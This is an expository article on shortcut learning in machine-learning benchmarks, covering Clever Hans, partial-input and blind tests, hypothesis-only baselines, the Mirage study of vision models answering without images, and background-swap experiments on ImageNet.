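# Shortcut learning in benchmarks: how dataset artefacts are detected and what human-level difficulty proves

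## What a shortcut is and why a test score does not show it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare machine-learning models and track their progress. Its designers claim that a model that scores well has a certain ability, such as recognising objects or drawing inferences from text. That claim can be false even when the score is accurate. The model may reach the right answers through a regularity in the data that has nothing to do with the task, which is called shortcut learning, or it may have seen the answers during training. In both cases the score looks the same as it would for a model that has the ability. Psychologists faced the same problem with animals long before such models existed, most famously with a horse.

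### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, who showed him to visitors in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to add and multiply, read numerals and words, spell, give the weekday of a date and identify musical notes. Fraud seemed unlikely, since he also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched for signals and reported no tricks.

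The psychologist Carl Stumpf began a closer investigation that October, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) reported that 98% of 42 answers were right when the questioner could see the number card Hans was to read, compared with 8% of 49 when nobody present could see it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the totals. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or agitation in the horse could not explain the failures.

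Next he varied what Hans could see. Hans wore large blinders while the questioner stood either out of view or a step further forward, in view. Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the difference.

An earlier test with smaller blinders had nearly hidden Hans's reliance on a visual cue. In 39 of its 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked round the edge of the blinders, and Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans saw no one. Counted that way, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, so he appeared not to need a visual cue.

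The sign was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, and Hans stopped at 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until the 14th tap, and Hans stopped at 14.

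In an ordinary performance, the questioner's head jerked on the same tap that gave the right answer. The horse could therefore have succeeded either by counting or by watching for the jerk, and thousands of spectators could not tell which by seeing more successes. Pfungst's conditions worked because they separated the right answer from the cue.

### The terms, and a taxonomy of decision rules

The *intended ability* is the ability a benchmark's designers say a high score demonstrates. For Hans, it was arithmetic. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well on the benchmark without using that ability, such as "stop when the head goes up". An *artefact* is a pattern in a dataset that results from how people made the dataset and predicts the right answer, but is not part of the task.

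An artefact is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a property of the person or model answering the questions. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, but call the regularity in the data a spurious correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from sampling, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of one class. Both kinds can become artefacts of a benchmark, because even photographs collected without any selection reflect the animals' habits. Whether a correlation counts as an artefact depends on the task, so the water would be relevant evidence in a benchmark on recognising habitats.

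Designers usually shuffle one collection of items, train models on most of it and hold back the rest as the *standard test split*. The test items therefore carry the same artefacts as the training items. *Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. *Memorisation* is answering an item by recalling it or a near copy of it. Contamination makes memorisation possible but does not prove it, since a model trained on an item may still work out the answer.

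In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules into nested sets and illustrate them with a toy task in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

The widest set holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as "say star if the picture contains a white pixel". A smaller set inside it holds the rules that fit the training pictures. A lookup table of those pictures would fit them perfectly and fail on any new one. A still smaller set holds the rules that also pass a standard test split, including at least three: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The innermost set holds only the rules that still work when conditions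 change. Counting pixels fails when the sizes vary, and going by location fails when the shapes are moved.

When Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on the task, it learned the location rule. It did well on new pictures from the same source but did no better than random guessing when location no longer matched the category. The network could not have learned from the training pictures that shape was the intended rule, because all three rules fit them. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the type of network also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have learned this shortcut.

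Contamination means that the test pictures were already in the training data. A lookup table then passes the test too, so it appears to generalise even though it is no use on other pictures. Tests under changed conditions cannot fully rule out shortcuts either, because a rule that still works after two changes may fail under a third that nobody has tried.

### Why a random split cannot separate two rules

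Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In it, 95% of the cows stand on grass and the rest on sand, while 95% of the camels stand on sand and the rest on grass. A designer shuffles the photographs, trains a model on 800 and tests it on the other 200. If the test set has the same proportions as the whole collection, 190 of its animals stand on their usual ground and 10 on the other kind.

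One rule answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, whatever the animal. Another uses the animal's shape and gets 8 photographs wrong, all with the animal half hidden. The designer then edits the test photographs, replacing all the grass with sand and vice versa.

| Rule | Right on the 190 usual backgrounds | Right on the 10 unusual ones | Standard test split | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
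| Background | 190 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| Shape | 182 | 10 | 96% | 96% |

A random shuffle makes the training and test photographs alike in every respect, on average, including the grass. Testing on the held-back photographs catches a rule that works only on the 800 training photographs, but it misses the background rule, which works equally well on both sets because the same 95% holds in each.

The two rules give the same answer on 182 of the 200 test photographs. On the other 18, the shape rule is right on 10 and the background rule on 8, a difference that chance would often produce. A much larger test would establish that the shape rule scores 96% and the background rule 95%. But someone who has only a model and its score still couldn't tell which rule the model uses, because a score in the mid-nineties fits both. If the animals had stood on their usual ground in 97% of the photographs, the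 background rule would have scored higher, and a designer who picked the rule with the higher score would have picked the shortcut.

The standard split already contained 10 photographs that distinguish the two rules, since one rule gets them all right and the other gets them all wrong. But they make up 5% of the average score, and nobody can pick them out without first suspecting that the model is using the ground.

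*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a real version of the cow example. An image-recognition system correctly classified cows in pictures of Alpine pastures. When a cow appeared in an unusual setting, the system missed it and returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", each with a confidence of at least 0.97. These pictures are illustrations and give no error rate.

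Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a language model to detect fake news on a collection of 10,083 Urdu articles. The fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, apparently because genuine breaking news tends to arrive as short wire dispatches. On a random 80/20 split, the model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.929 out of 1. Haroon then tested it on a second collection, half fake and half real, in which both classes averaged 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, so it was right about half the time. A rule that long articles are fake would produce this result, because nearly all the articles in the second collection are long. However, the two collections also differ in subject matter, so length is not the only possible explanation.

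### Why networks learn shortcuts

The usual training procedure does nothing to rule out a shortcut. It adjusts a classifier until its answers match the labels on the training pictures. This explains why a network *can* end up with a rule based on the background, but not why networks so often do, even when the intended cue is in the same pictures and predicts the label slightly better.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a cue. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the label, so a cue that indicates the correct label in 90% of items has a predictivity of 0.9. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They built artificial data with two cues in each item. They held one at a predictivity of 0.9 and made the other less predictive, but amplified it to make it more available.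 With enough amplification, networks relied mainly on the less predictive cue. When that cue had a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification of 64 to 1, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. Linear models showed little of this bias.

For an idealised two-layer network they also derived how the two properties trade off. Let *a* be a cue's amplification and *μ* a number that rises with its predictivity (the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area below it). The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

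*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂² > 0,

that is, when cue 1 has the larger product of *a* and *μ*. In the cow example the predictivities are 0.95 for the background and 0.96 for the shape, which gives *μ* values of about 1.64 and 1.75. The background would then win as soon as it was some 6% more available. The derivation assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data, so the 6% is no forecast for a real image classifier. It does show how little extra availability can make up for a small deficit in predictivity.

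Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs. They trained a standard image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label and varying how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell steeply, far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on those pictures recovered when they enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed its colour. This recovery is the better evidence that availability is a separate factor, because the edits weaken the background as a visual cue without changing how often it matches the label.

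In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) focus on simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to settle on the simplest cue that works. They measure a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the cue allows. In one experiment, they joined handwritten digits to photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four common image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and randomising the photographs did not change their answers. The photographs were also learnable, since a network given only the photographs scored 95.4%.

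In their other experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while the complex cues were always right. Small networks relied on the simple cue and scored about 95% on the test. When they removed the simple cue from the data, the same kind of network learned the complex cues and scored 100%. The shortcut had therefore lowered the score by about five points even on the standard split, but few people would have been alarmed by a score of 95%.

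These datasets are built to keep each cue separate. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on such data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity probably doesn't fully explain which cue a model learns. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which models learned a shortcut that was no easier than the intended rule, and note that noise in the intended cue can also make a model favour the shortcut.

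### Three questions to keep apart

There are three questions to answer about a shortcut: whether the data contains an artefact that it could use, whether a given model uses that artefact, and what the model's score then means. Evidence on one of these does not settle the others.

An auditor can look for an artefact without having a particular model in mind, for instance by comparing article lengths across classes or by running a partial-input test, which scores a model on items that lack something the intended solution needs. A positive result shows that the benchmark contains an artefact, but not that a given model uses it. The stars and moons data, for example, contained a location shortcut that a convolutional network could not have used.

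To learn whether a model uses the artefact, a researcher must change the cue without changing the right answer, then check whether the model's answers change with the cue. Pfungst did this with the horse Clever Hans by keeping his head down until Hans had tapped 20 times.

Even then, the meaning of the score is still unclear, because performance on a test can differ from competence, the underlying ability. The networks that ignored the trucks in Shah and colleagues' joined images learned trucks easily when the digits were removed. Mixed cases will also be common. A model that scored 60% on the swapped cows and camels would fit neither the background rule nor the shape rule, and whether it "recognises cows" would depend on what the designers had claimed their benchmark measured.

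## Tests that withhold part of the input

A partial-input test is an easy way to look for artefacts. For questions about photographs, the auditor hides the photographs and checks whether a model still scores well above guessing. The auditor does not need to suspect a particular artefact beforehand, such as grass in the background of cow photographs.

### How to run a partial-input test

The auditor first removes a part of the input that the item needs to test the intended ability, such as the image in an image question or the data file in a data-analysis task. The method of removal also matters, because a model may react to a gap in the prompt. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced every word of the questions in multiple-choice tests with a placeholder, which kept the prompt's layout intact.

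The auditor then chooses a probe, the model that answers the reduced items. Testing an existing model unchanged shows what it can already answer without the missing part. Training a probe on reduced items and their answers shows what a model could learn from the dataset without that part. Trained probes can be very simple. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf text classifier that considers only which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a classifier built on ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model, for the same purpose. A stronger probe may find patterns that a weaker one misses, so any one probe's score is a lower limit on how well the answers can be predicted from the reduced items.

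A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random guessing among *k* options gets 1/*k* of the items right on average. If one answer is correct more often than the others, always choosing it does better than random guessing, so the auditor also computes this majority baseline. The number of items also matters because guessing scores vary by chance. On 1,000 four-option items, random guessing scores between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases.

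A trained probe must be tested on items outside its training set, since it could otherwise succeed by memorising the answers. If it beats both baselines, the benchmark can be at least partly solved without the removed part. An artefact, general knowledge or contamination could explain this, but the score alone does not show which.

### Hypotheses without premises, options without questions

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A poster by Gururangan and colleagues gives the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick. Because the label describes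 a relation between the two sentences, the hypothesis alone should not help a model predict it.

On SNLI, one of the two main collections of the time, a simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67% of items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, the other main collection, it scored 53.9% on test items from the same kinds of text as the training items and 52.3% on items from other kinds. Always giving the most common label scored about 35% on both sets.

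Gururangan and colleagues traced part of this to negation and vague wording, which both correlate strongly with particular labels. They suspect that the instructions given to the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses are responsible. A worker asked for a true sentence about two dogs in a field can use general words like "animals" and "outdoors", or add a "not" when asked for a false one. If thousands of workers did the same, they would leave a pattern that word counts can detect.

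Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. It significantly beat the majority baseline on six. They pointed to word choice and grammaticality as likely cues, and recommended that anyone presenting a new inference model also report a version that receives only hypotheses.

The probe can also sort the test items. Gururangan and colleagues labelled the SNLI items that their classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard", then scored three existing models that received both sentences. The best model got 86.8% of the whole test set right, but 93.4% of the easy items and 72.7% of the hard ones. The other two showed similar gaps. These gaps suggest that the models had learned the same cues as the probe, but the evidence is weaker than it appears, because an item with unusual wording may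 also be harder for a model that reasons properly from the premise.

A small gap between the probe and the full model can also mean that the full model did poorly, rather than that the partial input reveals the answers. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced inference items that people wrote, over three rounds, to defeat existing models. On the second round's items, a model given both sentences scored 43.3% and one given only the hypothesis scored 42.6%. On the third round's items, the scores were 43.0% and 41.5%. Both models were only eight to ten points above the one in three expected from guessing, so the hypotheses alone do not reveal the answers. The full model probably scored so low because the test items are very difficult. Poor training data is an unlikely cause, because training on the same 163,000 or so examples gave the full model about 86% on MultiNLI, as much as an older model reached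 with 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI.

In multiple-choice tests, the auditor can withhold the question and show only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger found in 2024 that language models can sometimes still choose the correct answer. Song and Park report newer figures for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks. Every item had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

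| Benchmark | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy with the question masked |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.2% | 32.5% |

The CommonsenseQA figure is within the range expected from guessing. The figure for HellaSwag, which asks how a short passage continues, is the furthest above chance. A language model generated the wrong endings, while the right ones come from real text, so the options may differ in style as well as in how well they fit the passage. The tested models may also have seen HellaSwag items in training, which masking the question doesn't rule out.

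### Evidence, topic labels and data files

In fact verification, a system decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to tell. Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers given only the claim could partly solve FEVER, a large fact-verification benchmark. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, examined the evidence instead. One way to create items with the "insufficient" answer is to leave the evidence field empty or put a fixed placeholder in it. The benchmark then withholds part of the input only for items with that answer, which makes the missing evidence an artefact.

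Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier on scientific claims, with placeholders in place of insufficient evidence. It identified the "not enough" items perfectly when the test items also had placeholders. It scored zero for that answer when the evidence shared many words with the claim but did not settle it. On 54 such items that human annotators had confirmed, it recognised none and usually answered that the evidence supported the claim. An otherwise identical classifier trained on related but insufficient evidence recognised 69% of them. The researchers chose the placeholder as a deliberately extreme case, so these figures show what a classifier can learn from such a design but don't measure how badly existing benchmarks are affected.

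Before any training on the task, a 7-billion-parameter language model did well on the difficult items. After training on placeholders, it failed like the other models, so the shortcut had displaced an ability it already had.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular fake-news collection of about 45,000 articles by giving a classifier only the subject field, a topic label attached to each article. The classifier reached an F1 of 1.000. Every real article has one of two labels and every fake article has one of six others, so the label alone reveals whether an article is real or fake.

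Most models for this task receive the text and may never see that field. Verma therefore removed it along with two other giveaways: the name of the news agency Reuters, which appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 6,251 duplicate articles. A text classifier's F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, and it was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words. All the real articles come from one newswire, and its house style seems to pervade the text so thoroughly that deleting individual words could not remove it. Three classifiers trained on the collection did little better than chance at ranking the claims in LIAR, an independent benchmark, by how likely they were to be false. But LIAR consists of short claims rather than articles, so the change of style could explain some of that failure, as the change of subject could in Haroon's test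 on Urdu news.

Models can answer some questions in data-analysis benchmarks without the file that the questions refer to. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld the files from three such benchmarks. Accuracy dropped by 86.8% on DAEval but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. DAEval consists mostly of short calculations, whose results are hard to guess. QRData includes questions about causes, and general knowledge may suggest the answers to many of them. For their own collection, Nie and colleagues discarded any task that at least three of five leading models solved without the file, but this filter keeps tasks that one or two of the models solved.

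### Training a probe on the test set

Blind tests, which withhold the image, are about as old as image benchmarks themselves. The designers of VQA, an early collection of questions about photographs, reported scores for the questions alone in 2015. Such a test usually records an existing model's blind score. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that this can miss patterns that no current model has learned but that the next one will, once it is trained on similar questions.

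VSI-Bench asks about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench asks similar questions about images. More than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that involve one. A model that has not been exposed to the benchmark has no basis for favouring books.

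Brown and colleagues use their Test-set Stress-Test to look for such patterns in the test set itself. They divide the questions at random into five equal parts. They then train Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot process images, on the text of the questions, the options and the right answers from four parts, and have it answer the questions in the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so the answer to every question comes from a model that was not trained on it.

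Each question *x* receives a bias score *s*(*x*). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigns to the right option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's number is to the true one. For example, if a question asks how many chairs are in a room with two chairs, and "2" is the usual answer in the other four folds, the model learns to predict "2" and gets a high *s*(*x*). Designers can use the scores to find questions that need rewriting or removal. The average over all questions estimates how much of the benchmark is solvable without visual input.

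That average still includes correct answers that come from general knowledge. A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without training on the benchmark. Brown and colleagues therefore run the same language model on the same questions before this training and subtract the resulting *zero-shot* score from the average. The difference is the gain from patterns the model learned in the other folds.

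| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding.) Programs generate most VSI-Bench and CV-Bench questions from templates, which probably explains why these two benchmarks have the largest gains. MMStar is a control, because its designers had already removed questions that language models could answer blind. The probe's zero-shot scores are 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two would look equally sound in an ordinary blind test. Training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

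MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images, shows the opposite pattern. Training adds almost nothing, yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Blind scores on MMMU also rise with the size of the language model, whereas on VSI-Bench they stay flat. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pre-training. That knowledge may include the MMMU questions themselves. The small gain from training doesn't rule this out, because subtracting the zero-shot score removes anything the model already knew.

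The exact gains depend on details of the method. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's replies began with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those replies the credit a random guess would earn. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would have come from learning the answer format. On MMMU, counting right answers instead of averaging probabilities changes the gain from −0.7 to +5.4, about the same as the control. Random folds can also put questions about the same room in both the training and test data. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room together, the VSI-Bench gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0.

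Models can pick up these patterns without any access to the test set. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms and trained a video model on them. Its score with video rose by 20.4 points and its blind score by 18.8. Someone who saw only the first figure would probably have credited the training with improving the model's spatial reasoning. (Brown and colleagues went on to prune VSI-Bench.)

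### The Mirage study

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three biomedical ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They ran every model on every benchmark twice, the second time blind, without the images or video frames. They kept the prompt the same, including its instruction to use the missing image. For GPT-5.1 they also lowered the reasoning setting from high to medium, because some blind runs at the high setting never finished. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two settings on the datasets where they compared them.

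They then divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average across the benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks toward the upper end.

The models often gave no sign that anything was missing. In a separate test, the Stanford group sent a wider range of models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models described the absent image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. One reported the number on a Texas licence plate. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. When they added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages in 90% to 100% of cases.

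Other groups have since found the same behaviour. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training recipe that cut the rate for ten base models from 45–88% to 3–18%, but also made them sometimes refuse when the right image was present. A mirage rate measures how often a model answers when it should have objected. It differs from a blind score because the answers may all be wrong.

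To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers commonly tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks and found that it scored lower on all of them with this instruction than when the image was left out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the instruction in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. Screening with the instruction would therefore miss some questions that a model can answer without the image when it isn't told that the image is missing.

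They suggest that a model draws on hidden patterns when it behaves as if an image were present but not when it guesses, though they acknowledge this is an inference. The two prompts also differ in that only the instruction to guess asks the model to write down its reason. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to the benchmark. All the prompts in the main runs, with and without images, named it.

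Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays, most of them in a public training set. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, has 3 billion parameters and cannot process images. After training on 100,000 of the questions with the X-rays removed, it outscored every leading model in the comparison on the held-out test set and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so contamination in pre-training is unlikely.

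The probe learned from 100,000 worked examples how ReXVQA's questions and answers go together, whereas radiologists are trained to read X-rays. The result is therefore no evidence about who would do better with a patient's scan. But if a vision model outscored radiologists on ReXVQA, that alone would not show that it reads X-rays well, because a model can do the same without seeing any.

### Correcting for chance

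The ratio of blind score to full score overstates how much a model can do without the image, because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 60% of five-option questions correctly with the images and 45% without them. The ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. But a model that knew nothing would get 20%, so the comparison should be between what each score adds to that:

(*b* − *c*) / (*f* − *c*) = (45 − 20) / (60 − 20) ≈ 0.63,

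where *b* is the blind score, *f* the full score and *c* the score from guessing. The fewer the options, the larger the distortion. On yes/no questions, a model with 80% with images and 50% without has a ratio of 0.63, although its blind score is exactly what a coin would earn.

Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to apply this correction to three models on three of their benchmarks. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options, and their version of MMMU-Pro has four.

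| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
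| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The effect is smaller after the correction, but it remains. These models achieve between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance score without the images. That is still a serious fault in benchmarks of visual understanding, and MMMU-Pro's designers had already removed questions that language models could answer from text.

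The table also seems to conflict with one of the main claims by Asadi and colleagues, that accuracy without images (the blind score) exceeded the amount the images added for every model and benchmark. For Gemini-3-Pro, images added 36.7 points to a blind score of 32.1% on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. These blind scores come from the counts the group published for its B-Clean filter, so separate runs may explain the mismatch. Even without the mismatch, the comparison favours the blind score because it includes correct guesses. On the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD, guessing gives 50% and images can add at most another 50 points, so the claim holds for almost any model that guesses.

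Gemini-3-Pro has the best score with images and the worst without them on all three benchmarks. It may depend more on the images, or it may have declined to answer more often when they were missing. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that reasonably declines can score below chance, and the corrected figure then understates what it could have inferred from the text.

Pooling several models' answers inflates the blind success rate further. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* cites the Mirage study for the finding that, on about three quarters of the questions, at least one of three leading models answered correctly without the image. No single model in the table reached 50%. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

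### What a failed or successful probe leaves open

A benchmark may contain artefacts even when a probe does no better than guessing. In a hypothetical set of yes/no questions about photographs, half the photographs are in colour and half in black and white, while half the questions end in a question mark and half in a full stop. The answer happens to be "yes" whenever a colour photograph goes with a question mark or a black-and-white one with a full stop, and "no" otherwise. Each punctuation mark and each kind of photograph goes with "yes" half the time, so a probe that receives only the questions or only the photographs scores 50%. A model that receives both can score 100% by checking only colour and punctuation.

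Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber warned in 2019 that a dataset can contain artefacts even when a partial-input test fails to find them, and Brown and colleagues accept this as a limit on their own method. The warning applies to the near-zero gain on MMMU and to the four inference datasets on which Poliak and colleagues found little with their hypothesis-only model. A text-only probe also cannot detect artefacts that are entirely in the images.

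Srikanth and Rudinger argued in 2022 that a successful probe does not show that models given the whole item ignore the part withheld from the probe. For example, a hypothesis-only classifier got every hard SNLI item wrong, yet the best model with access to both sentences got 72.7% of them right. It could hardly have done so from the same cues, so it must have used the premise on many of those items. We cannot tell from its scores whether it also used the premise on the easy items, where the hypothesis's wording and the premise point to the same answer.

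In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) collected answers to questions about images from two open models, with and without the image. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if it agreed with the blind answer and used similar words. On matched pairs of examples, a simple classifier predicted this label from a model's internal activations with 72% accuracy for one model and 61% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from the text alone, while others come from a false picture that the model forms internally. If so, rewriting the questions would prevent only the first kind. They leave a causal test of this to future work.

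A label based on matching answers with and without the image is only a proxy for whether a model ignored the image. A model would also give matching answers if it examined a chest X-ray, found the pneumonia that the question had led it to expect, and described it in the usual terms. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs an image that contradicts what the question suggests.

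## Finding artefacts in image collections

Most object-recognition benchmarks have no question text, so auditors have to look for artefacts in the images. Even without a particular artefact in mind, they can edit regions of the images, train a classifier to tell where an image came from, map the pixels a model relies on, or test for traces of processing that people cannot see.

### Removing or swapping the background

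In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They then edited the images using annotators' boxes around the objects and an outline-tracing program. One version covers the object with strips copied from its surroundings, leaving only background. Others place the object on the background of a different photograph, which comes from the same class, a random class or always the next class on the list.

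They trained one network on the ordinary photographs and another on objects with random backgrounds. Guessing would score 11.1%.

| Test images | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Background from the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Background from the next class | 48.8% | 71.1% |
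| Background only | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The first network reaches 40.5% accuracy on backgrounds alone, which shows that backgrounds predict the class. Its accuracy is 20 points lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones, so it also relies on backgrounds when the object is present.

Xiao and colleagues compared random backgrounds with same-class backgrounds because both versions involve cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges that could cause errors whatever the new background is. The first network lost 12 points on same-class backgrounds, even though the scenery still matched the correct answer. If they had compared random backgrounds with the unedited photographs, they would have measured a drop of 32 points and wrongly attributed all of it to the background.

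The same problem affects their estimate that this network needs the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They counted the images that the network classified correctly before editing but misclassified with a random background, so the count includes errors caused by the pasting.

They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's class. In the original photographs, the background misled the network only about 3% of the time. Models with higher ImageNet scores classified backgrounds alone more accurately but lost less accuracy when the background changed, so a model can be good at using a cue without depending on it heavily.

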